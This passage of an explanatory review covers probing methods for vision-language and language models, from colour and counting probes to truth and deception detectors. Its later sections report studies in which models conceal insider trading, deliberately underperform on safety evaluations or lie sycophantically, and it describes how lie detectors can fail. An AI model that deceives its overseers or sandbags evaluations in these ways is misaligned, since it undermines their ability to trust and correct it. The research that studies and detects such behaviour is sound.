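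The map does show that the model's attention reached the logo, including the part with the extra circle. This rules out the explanation that the model erred because it never attended to the badge. But to count the circles, the model must also represent them as separate objects, register that there are five, and carry this number to the position where it chooses the answer. One would expect attention on all five circles whether the model did all this and the association between Audi and four then outweighed the result, or the model used the whole badge to recognize the brand and never counted anything.

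A comparison with the ordinary logo would help only if the two hypotheses predicted different maps, and it is not clear that they do. A model would attend to the entire badge whether it counts four circles or recognizes a brand. Similarly, heat on the banana is consistent with a model that encoded the blue and overrode it, or with one that recognized the fruit by its shape and registered no colour.

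The choice of layer and token also makes the map harder to interpret. A model predicts each token from the position before it. If the weights on the map belong to the token "4", the model computed them after choosing "4", so they cannot have influenced the choice. If they belong to the preceding position, they come from the last attention step, when most of the computation is over. The appendix also presents individual examples without a rate, so it is hard to know how typical the Audi case is.

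Vo and colleagues answer this objection well with evidence beyond the heat map. On altered logos, 93% of the models' answers were the familiar number, whereas poor vision alone should produce scattered wrong counts. The altered animal pictures were clear enough that people who saw each one for two seconds counted correctly 94% of the time. Tripling the width of the pictures raised the models' average accuracy by less than three points, which suggests that missing detail was not the main obstacle. A linear probe on another model distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy, although the model itself did no better than chance.

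Vo and colleagues' most telling evidence comes from strengthening the association without changing the objects. When they wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture, average accuracy fell by 4.49 points. Some answers that had been right must have become wrong, although the picture still contained everything the model needed to count correctly. In those cases the model had evidently been able to get the right number, and adding the name led it to a wrong one.

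This is strong evidence that familiar associations drive many of the wrong answers, and reasonable evidence that some models encode the correct count in some pictures. The evidence is weaker for the Audi logo, because the probe concerned animals' legs and a different model. The 93% figure doesn't separate the two hypotheses, since a model that cannot tell the circles apart and relies on what it knows about Audi will also answer "4".

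Another of their experiments suggests that logos may be a special case. Two Molmo models can point to objects, giving the coordinates of each one before counting. When they pointed at the legs of altered animals, their accuracy rose from 46–49% to 83–90%. On altered logos, pointing raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 9% for the larger model and 20% for the smaller. Going through the items one by one should help a model that can tell them apart but tends to skip the count. It hardly helped on logos, which suggests that these models had trouble separating the small, crowded elements. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have had the same trouble with the five circles highlighted on its attention map.

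## Probes that test whether the evidence was encoded

An attention map can show that a model attended to all five circles of the altered Audi logo, but not whether its activations contained the number five. To find out what an activation contains, researchers usually train a probe. A successful probe supports claim 1 in the banana example, that some stated method can recover the information. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate, but their accuracy must be interpreted with care.

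### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a vision-language model still holds the colour of a fruit at layer 20. She runs pictures of fruit in many colours through the model and records the average activation over the patches that show the fruit. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The probe takes an activation *h* and returns a probability for each colour:

*probabilities = softmax(A h + b)*

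*A* contains a row of numbers for each colour, and *b* contains a single number for each. Training adjusts both until the probe gives high probabilities to the right colours. Suppose there are only two colours and each activation has two numbers. If the row for blue is (2, −1), the row for yellow is (−1, 2), and *b* is zero for both, an activation of (3, 1) scores 5 for blue and −1 for yellow, so the probability of blue is 99.8%.

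The researcher then tests the probe on pictures it wasn't trained on. If the probe does much better than guessing, the colour is linearly recoverable at that layer and those positions. A multilayer probe adds one or more layers of artificial neurons before the final scores, so it can learn more complicated rules.

The choice of pictures matters as much as the choice of probe. If every banana in the collection is yellow, a probe meant to detect colour can learn to detect bananas instead. Only a test on bananas of other colours would reveal the mistake.

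### Reading a layer without training

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training set. A model normally multiplies only its final layer's activation by the stored vectors for its vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with an activation from an earlier layer and ranks the vocabulary by the resulting scores. If "blue" ranks near the top for a patch of peel, the activation there points in roughly the direction the model uses for the word "blue".

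*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the model LLaVA-1.6-7B. At image patches showing a plate, the top-ranked words were uninformative in the early layers but included "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. For a hat and a bowl, the object's name ranked first in the earliest layers.

The logit lens has no parameters to train, so it cannot learn the task itself. But it can only find information that the model stores in the format it uses for output words. An early layer could store colour in another format, so failing to find colour there is weak evidence that it is missing.

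### When the probe learns the task

A trained probe may be accurate because of what it learned in its own training rather than what the model encoded. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which the word kept wherever it appeared. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

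| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe that memorizes.

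Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random tags, has its own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt and found that it scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study therefore questioned the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe.

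A control is also useful only if it matches the shortcut the probe might take. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But a probe for colour might only recognize the type of fruit. It would do well on ordinary photographs, because most bananas are yellow, and fail when the colour labels are random, so its selectivity would be high even though it does not read colour.

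*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control to catch probes that rely on a feature merely correlated with the label. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from a chain of thought into another run will recover the answer. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls. Similarly, a probe for fruit colour could be tested by shuffling the colour labels within each type of fruit. A probe that detects only the type would do about as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones.

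### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is few when the probe confidently predicts the right label and many when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

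Bob also needs the probe, and one way to avoid sending it is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any prediction. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, retraining as more labels arrive:

*description length = cost of the first block + cost of each later block under a probe trained on all earlier blocks*

Suppose there are 1,000 pictures of fruit in four colours. The first 100 colour labels take 2 bits each to encode, or 200 bits. If the probe trained on them then gives the right colour a probability of 0.9, each remaining label takes about 0.15 bits and the total is about 337 bits. If that probability is only 0.5, each remaining label takes 1 bit and the total is 1,100 bits. (These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the probe does not improve after the first 100 labels.) A pattern that is easy to find in the activations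 gives a short description because the probe learns it from few examples.

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison between real and random tags on ELMo with a multilayer probe. On the first layer, accuracy was only modestly higher for real tags than for random ones (97.5% against 91.9%), but the random tags took more than five times as many bits to describe (515 kilobits against 96). On the layer below, where each word has the same vector in every sentence, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still took more bits to describe (302 kilobits against 173).

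A second way of calculating the length, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's parameters, gave similar results. It also removed unneeded neurons from the probe. On the first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers, while the one for random tags kept 272 and 260. On the layer below, Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The method is still in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

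A probe can detect the wrong property even when researchers check its selectivity and description length. If shape predicts colour in the training pictures, a colour probe that relies on shape may still have a short description length.

### What a perfect probe would find

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. If the purpose of a probe is to measure how much information an activation contains, they argued, a researcher should use the best probe available, however complex. The quantity to estimate is then the mutual information, or how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property:

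*I(colour; activation) = H(colour) − H(colour | activation)*

*H* is uncertainty in bits. A weak probe leaves more uncertainty than necessary and so underestimates the information. On this view, a probe can learn to predict the property only from activations that carry information about it, so "the activation encodes the property" and "the probe has learned the task" are not competing explanations.

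But mutual information is also subject to a rule called the data-processing inequality. Processing a signal can lose information about its source but cannot add any:

*I(colour; activation) ≤ I(colour; picture)*

Pimentel and colleagues proved the corresponding result for BERT. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so both contain exactly the same information about grammar. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about language but nothing about BERT. A vision encoder's activations can't contain more information than the picture, and they may contain less because the encoder may discard detail.

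Pimentel and colleagues found that real probes can underestimate how much information a model's activations contain. They compared BERT's activations with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors, but in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was lower because the probes had limited training data. The probes were measuring how easily they could extract the information, and Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

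A strong enough probe could read the blue banana's colour directly from the pixels. The term "encoded" is therefore useful only if it means that a stated method, such as a linear probe at layer 20 trained on a specified number of pictures, can easily extract the information. If it meant only that some classifier could recover the information, every undamaged picture file would encode the fruit's colour.

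*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) formally defines usable information as how much an activation reduces uncertainty about a property when the predictor must come from a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that an activation can have high total information about a property but little that a linear classifier can use, if it encodes the property in a complicated way. Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, even though total information cannot.

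The same probe accuracy can therefore mean different things for different properties. Average pixel values are enough to tell a blue banana from a yellow one, so a linear probe that finds the colour at layer 20 shows mainly that the model has not lost it. A linear classifier would have much more trouble counting circles or legs from raw pixels. The 95% accuracy that Vo and colleagues' probe achieved on four-legged and five-legged animals is thus better evidence that the model had computed something from the input, provided that the pictures did not differ in some other way that the probe could have used. Neither probe result establishes that the model used the information. Testing that requires an intervention, such as erasing the information from the activations.

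### Counting errors with encoded evidence

Veikherman and colleagues used a probe to estimate how often vision-language models answer wrongly even though their activations contain the evidence. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in ordinary photographs and gave them a list of possible answers. The dataset has 6,074 photographs, with the region and attributes of each object labelled.

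Their probe, VELens, combines the logit lens with a small trained classifier. For a question about colour, it works in four steps:

1. Take the image tokens inside the marked region of the object.
2. At each layer, rank the vocabulary for each token with the logit lens and calculate the share of competing colours that rank below the correct one. If "blue" beats nine of its ten competitors, the score is 0.9.
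3. Average the scores over the region, which gives one number per layer.
4. Use logistic regression, a linear classifier with two outcomes, to decide from these numbers whether the colour is present.

The classifier in the last step learns from the dataset's lists of attributes that each object has or lacks. Its input is only about 30 numbers, one per layer, instead of activations with thousands of entries, which limits how much it can memorize. A second probe tests whether the model's internals distinguish the object's region from the rest of the picture. Evidence counts as encoded only if both probes are positive.

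The best combination of probes achieved an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The probes were positive for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Veikherman and colleagues call these errors visual-utilization failures and conclude that the main problem is using the evidence rather than encoding it.

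### The bounds and their assumption

A probe can miss evidence that is present or detect evidence that is absent, so Veikherman and colleagues also proved bounds on the true share. Let *μ* be the share of errors for which the evidence was encoded, and *m* the share for which the probe is positive. They alter each picture to make the object more prominent, and separately to make it less clear, without changing the correct answer. The probe is then positive for shares *m₊* and *m₋* of the same errors. The theorem states:

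*1 − (1 − m) / (1 − m₋) ≤ μ ≤ m / m₊*

The lower bound comes from the errors without encoded evidence, which are a share 1 − *μ* of all errors. If the probe is negative for at least a share 1 − *m₋* of them, these negative results make up at least (1 − *m₋*)(1 − *μ*) of all errors. That share cannot exceed the probe's total share of negative results, 1 − *m*, and rearranging this inequality gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows in the same way from the positive results, assuming that the probe detects encoded evidence at a rate of at least *m₊*.

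Suppose, for illustration, that the probe is positive for 70% of errors, for 85% after highlighting the object and for 10% after blurring it. The share of errors that are failures to use encoded evidence would then be at least 1 − 0.30/0.90 ≈ 67% and at most 0.70/0.85 ≈ 82%.

Veikherman and colleagues highlighted the object by blurring its surroundings and degraded it by adding noise. The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Highlighting had little effect on the probe, so the upper bounds were not very informative.

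The algebra is correct, but the lower bound assumes that the probe is positive no more often on errors without encoded evidence than on degraded pictures. Nobody can check this assumption directly. Veikherman and colleagues argue that degrading a picture removes the evidence only imperfectly, so some positive results on degraded pictures will be correct. That is a good reason to expect the assumption to hold if the probe responds only to the evidence.

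However, a probe may also respond to cues that the noise destroys. Suppose a vision encoder loses the red of a fire engine but keeps its shape, and the shape alone pushes the activations towards "red". The probe will be positive without any evidence of the actual colour. Heavy noise also obscures the shape, so the degraded picture would not reveal this kind of false positive. If the probe in the invented example were positive for 30% of errors without evidence, instead of at most 10%, the true share with evidence could be as low as (0.70 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.57, below the supposed minimum of 0.67.

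The published bounds can tolerate more false positives than the bound in this example. Veikherman and colleagues used fairly mild noise that left the objects recognizable, and their figures imply that the probe was still positive for roughly a third of LLaVA's errors. False positives would have to be more common than that to invalidate the lower bound. Shape also cannot explain a positive result in a case of prior override, because the shape of a blue banana, for example, suggests yellow.

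The upper bound is less secure because faint evidence may be encoded but harder for the probe to detect than evidence in a highlighted picture. In the invented example, if the probe found only 75% of the encoded evidence and had no false positives, the true share would be 0.70/0.75 = 0.93, above the supposed maximum of 0.82.

VELens tests each possible answer separately, so it can be positive for "brown" even if "orange" ranks higher, as long as "brown" beats most other colours. When a model calls a brown chair orange, a positive result for "brown" may mean only that the activations encode a colour somewhere between the two. Running the same probe on the model's wrong answers would help test this. If it were positive about as often for those answers, many of these errors would look more like uncertain perception than neglect of clear evidence.

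The noise test shows that VELens's results depend on more than the background. As noise on the object increased from none to 90% and the rest of the picture stayed the same, the share of LLaVA's original errors with a positive result fell from 86.5% to 10.4%.

### Evidence that the model never looked up

Even a perfect version of VELens would show only what the model encoded from the image, not whether the model used it to answer the question. In both models, image tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on tokens before it. The activations at the image tokens are therefore the same whether the user asks about the banana or the table.

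The photographs contain more than 17 objects on average. VELens is given the marked region of the right object, while the model has to find that object itself. If the model reports the colour of the wrong car, VELens may still find the right car's colour in the activations. The error is then counted, fairly, as a failure to use encoded evidence. But it doesn't show that the model detected the right colour and ignored it, because the colour may never have reached the position where the model chose its answer.

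Veikherman and colleagues also tried to help the models find the evidence by increasing attention from the text to the object's region at every layer. They added a constant to the attention scores, which multiplied the region's weights by about 7.4 relative to the others. This corrected 25.2% of errors with a positive probe result and 12% of those with a negative one, which suggests that the probe usefully distinguishes between errors. But about three quarters of the errors with supposedly encoded evidence remained, and the intervention also made almost 5% of the correct answers wrong.

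### The blank picture and the miscounted refusals

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, show how an accurate probe can seem to support a much larger claim about what a model knows. They asked nine vision-language models 1,000 questions about pictures, then replaced each picture with a black one. An ideal model would reply that it could see nothing. They wanted to know whether models that answered anyway had encoded that the picture was missing.

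A linear probe on the last text token distinguished the black pictures from the real ones with at least 99% accuracy at its best layer in every model. When Hong and Quan randomly labeled three models' activations for the real pictures, the same kind of probe performed at chance, so it could not simply separate any two groups. Since the last text token comes after both the picture and the question, the probe's high accuracy also shows that the information had reached the point where the answer begins, which VELens cannot show.

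But the probe detected only that the picture was missing. A black rectangle differs from a photograph in almost every patch, and it contains no answer for the model to encode. Earlier versions of the paper nonetheless took the result as a sign that models preserve the relevant evidence and ignore it. The corrected version drops that interpretation and says only that the models register the blank image. It adds that the probe does not test whether this information affects the answer, and cites patching experiments suggesting that such signals can be readable without having any effect.

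The correction also changed the paper's main result. Hong and Quan sort each model-question pair into one of four categories. Two preliminary tests check whether the black picture makes statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable, and whether it changes the model's output probabilities. A pair that passes both is labeled a "Robust Refusal" if the model then refuses, or "Visual Sycophancy" if it makes up an answer. The "Visual Sycophancy" label applies even though no user pressures the model in these tests.

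Earlier versions did not decide between these two categories by reading the response. They calculated a margin:

*margin = average log-probability per token of the model's response − the same average for a stock refusal*

A positive margin was supposed to mean that a made-up answer had beaten refusal. But the response was what the model had just written by choosing the most probable token at each step, so its average was bound to be high. The stock refusal was a fixed sentence that the model might never have phrased in that way. Suppose the model writes "The image you provided is completely black", with an average of −0.2, while the stock sentence "The image is completely black" has an average of −1.5. The margin is 1.3, so the old rule counts a clear refusal as a made-up answer. (The averages are invented.)

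The margin was positive for 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs that passed the preliminary tests, and the responses to 4,299 of those pairs were refusals. Hong and Quan corrected the labels by having another language model judge whether each recorded response was a refusal, so they did not need to rerun the tested models. The share of all 9,000 pairs labeled Visual Sycophancy fell from 75.9% to 28.1%, and the share labeled Robust Refusal rose from 0% to 47.8%.

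| Model | Made-up answers on black pictures (%) | Visual Sycophancy, old rule (%) | Visual Sycophancy, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 98.9 | 0.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2 | 70.3 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4 | 95.3 | 40.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0 | 79.9 | 71.8 |

The inconsistency was visible in the earlier versions, where Qwen3-VL-32B almost never made up an answer but had the highest rate of supposed sycophancy. Correcting the rule also changed the rank correlation between accuracy and Visual Sycophancy from 0.60 to −0.65, so more accurate models now appear to show less of it.

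The remaining 28.1% still depends on where Hong and Quan set their thresholds. It ranges from 14.7% to 35.8% as the required change in output probabilities varies. But the behaviour does occur, since 20 of 25 responses in this category in a small study with human annotators answered directly without indicating that the picture was blank.

In one of the paper's examples, a model that had received only a black picture was asked where some fruit had been bought. It replied that it was probably a grocery store, "as indicated by the presence of a grocery bag". The picture contained no bag, so seeing one cannot have produced the answer. In this case, we know the stated reason is false from the black picture, not from the probe.

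## Probes for belief and lying

The model that mentioned a grocery bag after receiving a black picture said something false, but it lied only if it believed the picture contained no bag. Likewise, claim 3 in the banana example is true only if the model treated the fruit as blue and didn't merely encode the colour. Philosophers have proposed conditions for calling an activation a belief, and researchers have trained probes to detect truth and lying directly.

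### When an activation represents something

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

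A probe that succeeds on new inputs is enough to show information. To show use, an intervention must remove the information from an activation, leave everything else in place and make the output worse. But nobody knows exactly how the later layers read an activation, and information hidden from one probe may still be available to them. Harding therefore requires the intervention *a* to increase the uncertainty *H* of every successful probe *g* that could plausibly stand in for the later layers:

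*H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))*

Here *h* is the original activation. The plausible probes might be all the accurate linear ones that are no larger than necessary.

An activation misrepresents an input when later layers, using the activation in their usual way, process the input as if it had a property it lacks. In Harding's example, BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb.

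In the banana example, this criterion separates a mistake from a possible lie. If the activations represent the fruit as yellow, a model that answers "yellow" is wrong but sincere. It could be lying only if they represent the fruit as blue. A colour probe may output "blue" in both cases, because it is trained to find any trace of the true colour, including one that the later layers never use.

A probe can extract a correct answer that the model does not believe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) illustrate this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* with an uncle whose stock predictions are always wrong. Someone who reverses his predictions will forecast well. Those forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but he believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly.

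Not everyone accepts misrepresentation as a criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a particular task.

### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for an internal representation of truth: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. With such a representation, the model would tag a sentence as true or false and then use the tag when it produces its output. Each condition can be met to varying degrees.

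Accuracy means that the beliefs a researcher extracts are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Someone learning to interpret a foreign speaker would start with obvious facts, such as whether it is raining. In the banana case, a researcher could start with what the model believes about red cars and yellow lemons. The blue banana cannot be part of this test because the model's belief about it is in dispute.

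Coherence means that the beliefs are consistent with one another. If the method assigns "The banana is blue" a probability of 0.9, it should assign "The banana is not blue" about 0.1, and rewording the sentence should make little difference. The method should also work on combinations such as "The banana is blue and the plate is white". The colour probe from the previous section gives probabilities that add up to one only because the softmax function forces them to, so their sum is not evidence of coherence in the model.

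Uniformity means that one method of reading beliefs works across subjects. A probe that separates true statements from false ones about fruit, cities and arithmetic is more likely to be detecting truth than one that works only on the colours of fruit, which is probably detecting colour. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as partly a practical requirement. A model could represent truth differently for each subject, but researchers would then have no way to read its beliefs about a new one.

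Use means that the representation guides the model's output the way a belief would. In one of their examples, a model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

In the blue banana case, it is harder to test whether the model uses its supposed belief, because a model accused of lying has by definition not acted on that belief when it answered. A researcher would have to look for the belief in another task, such as asking the model which tin of paint matches the fruit. If it picks blue, and picks another colour after an intervention on the supposed belief, it evidently treats the banana as blue in at least one task. If it picks yellow, it may still encode the banana as blue, but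 there is little reason to say that it believes this. Interpreting even a good result would require some assumption about the model's aims, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truth-teller.

### Probes for truth

Azaria and Mitchell trained early truth probes in 2023. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and recorded the activations of OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta. They trained a small neural network on these activations to tell true statements from false ones on five subjects, then tested it on the sixth. The probes did well, which suggested that they detected something more general than facts about animals or cities.

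Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the percentage of statements the probes classified correctly at the fourth-last layer.

| Subject | Ordinary statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on negations about the other subject |
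|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Companies | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 37.3% suggests the probes mostly responded to the pairing of "earth" with "orbits the sun", which stays the same when "doesn't" reverses the meaning. In the last column, the probes did poorly even though their training data also included the ordinary versions of the test statements.

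Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labelled statements altogether. Their method from 2022, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs consisting of a statement *x⁺* and its negation *x⁻*. The probe gives each a probability *p*, and training minimizes the sum of two losses:

*consistency loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))²*

*confidence loss = (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²*

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could meet this condition by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes that. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a total loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme probabilities however uncertain the model is, so the probe can at best reveal yes-or-no beliefs.

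Levinstein and Herrmann report that these probes were often over 80% accurate and, on average, slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. We would expect this if models sometimes represent a statement as true but write that it is false. But accuracy was lower, at 62.1%, on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the architecture of today's chatbots.

When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA-30B with simple statements and their negations, the losses were close to zero but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The probe had learned to detect the word "not". At the fourth-last layer, it gave an average of 0.990 to statements without a negation and 0.012 to statements with one, although only about half of each group were true. Burns and colleagues had normalized the activations to prevent this, but the normalization did not work on these sentences. The pairs Burns and colleagues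 used were longer and more structured, so the failure does not refute their results on those pairs.

More varied pairs might help, but coherence alone can't identify truth. For any statement *x*:

*P(x is true and widely believed) + P(x is false or not widely believed) = 1*

A probe for "true and widely believed" would therefore be just as consistent as a probe for truth.

Marks and Tegmark, also in 2023, used a simpler probe. They subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, and treated the result as a direction along which the model represents truth. Herrmann and Levinstein cite this work on both sides of the question. Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model uses this direction by altering activations along it while the model judged statements such as "Paris is in France". But they found different directions for affirmative and negative statements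 about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

Results are also mixed on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying. Transfer was much better in models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants. That training apparently moves sycophancy away from the directions that represent other kinds of truth, so a truth probe may miss a false answer that a chatbot gives to please its user.

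### What a truth probe may have found instead

Researchers can train a truth probe only on statements whose truth they can establish, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the true ones are also likely to be widely believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to assert. They compare the probe to an image classifier that is trained on pictures of cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and learns to recognize the background instead of the animal. Adding pictures of cows on sand could fix the classifier, but it is much harder to find statements that are true but disputed and still label them with confidence.

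A probe that tracks what people commonly say would be especially misleading in cases of prior override. It might score "This banana is yellow" as true because people often say that bananas are yellow. The researcher would then conclude that the model sincerely believed its answer, even if the model had represented the fruit as blue. Researchers could check for this by running the probe on recoloured fruit that the model describes correctly. If the probe still scores the usual colours as true, it is not measuring the model's beliefs about the picture.

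A probe may also track how likely the wording of a statement is. Language models learn to predict text, and in factual writing "Paris is the capital of" is followed by "France" far more often than by "Spain". A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore separate many true statements from false ones. Testing for this would require false statements with likely wording and true statements with unlikely wording.

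Finally, the model may be writing as a character. A model playing a company's press officer has to represent what the press officer would say. Its activations may mark a denial as appropriate for that speaker, and a probe trained on encyclopaedic statements could score the denial as true on that basis.

### Probes for deception

A deception probe is meant to detect when a model is misleading someone, whatever the subject. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on two sets of simple examples, one with instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with short role-play scenarios. They then tested whether the probes worked when Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

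A post on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* reports an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999 for a probe that detects deceptive responses. The probe caught 95% to 99% of these responses when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats. The team still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) corrected part of that result in *Did you lie?*. They found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score. Fixing this lowered the share of lies caught on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%. The AUC is unchanged because it does not depend on a threshold.

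Instructed lies are the most favorable case for these probes, because the researcher knows the truth, can check that the model states it when asked neutrally, and knows that the model was told to say something else. Cooney and colleagues built such a test from about 5,000 samples, with 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested two kinds of probe and two other detection methods on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four methods tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71.

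The signal can also generalize across languages. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000, even after the prompts were matched for length. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they lied only when instructed to.

High accuracy can still come from an irrelevant difference between the honest and deceptive examples. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that work on numerical summaries of a model's text. The detectors caught 89% of deliberate underperformance when the examples came from several models, but 2% when both kinds of example came from the same model, because they had learned to recognize which model wrote the text.

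### The shortage of reliable labels

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests whether detectors work on many kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, divided into seven datasets. Cooney and colleagues report that detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies in one dataset about hazardous knowledge.

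Labelling a response as a lie requires knowing what the model believes. According to EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, Liars' Bench asks the model about a topic several times without any pressure to lie and treats a consistent answer as its belief. Sometimes there is no consistent answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that the benchmark's creators left two models out of one dataset because they could not establish how those models described themselves under neutral conditions.

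Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that even a clear contradiction between two answers may not be a lie.

A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may only be producing a learned response, much as a stick insect deceives predators without planning to. To show that the model is deceiving strategically, researchers would have to vary what they tell it about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

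A model that says something false may be playing a part rather than lying, just as an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. In one test, the prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. The model denied the breach, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction.

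The prompt may instead have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. A benchmark that compares Gemini's answer after being told it is Qwen with its usual answer would count the changed answer as a lie, although Gemini may have accepted what it was told.

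Labelling a response as a lie only when the model admits it in its chain of thought would avoid some of this ambiguity. But as Smith and colleagues point out, this would count every deception the model doesn't admit as honest, so nobody could tell whether a detector works on the cases where it would be most useful.

### Lies that a model was trained to tell

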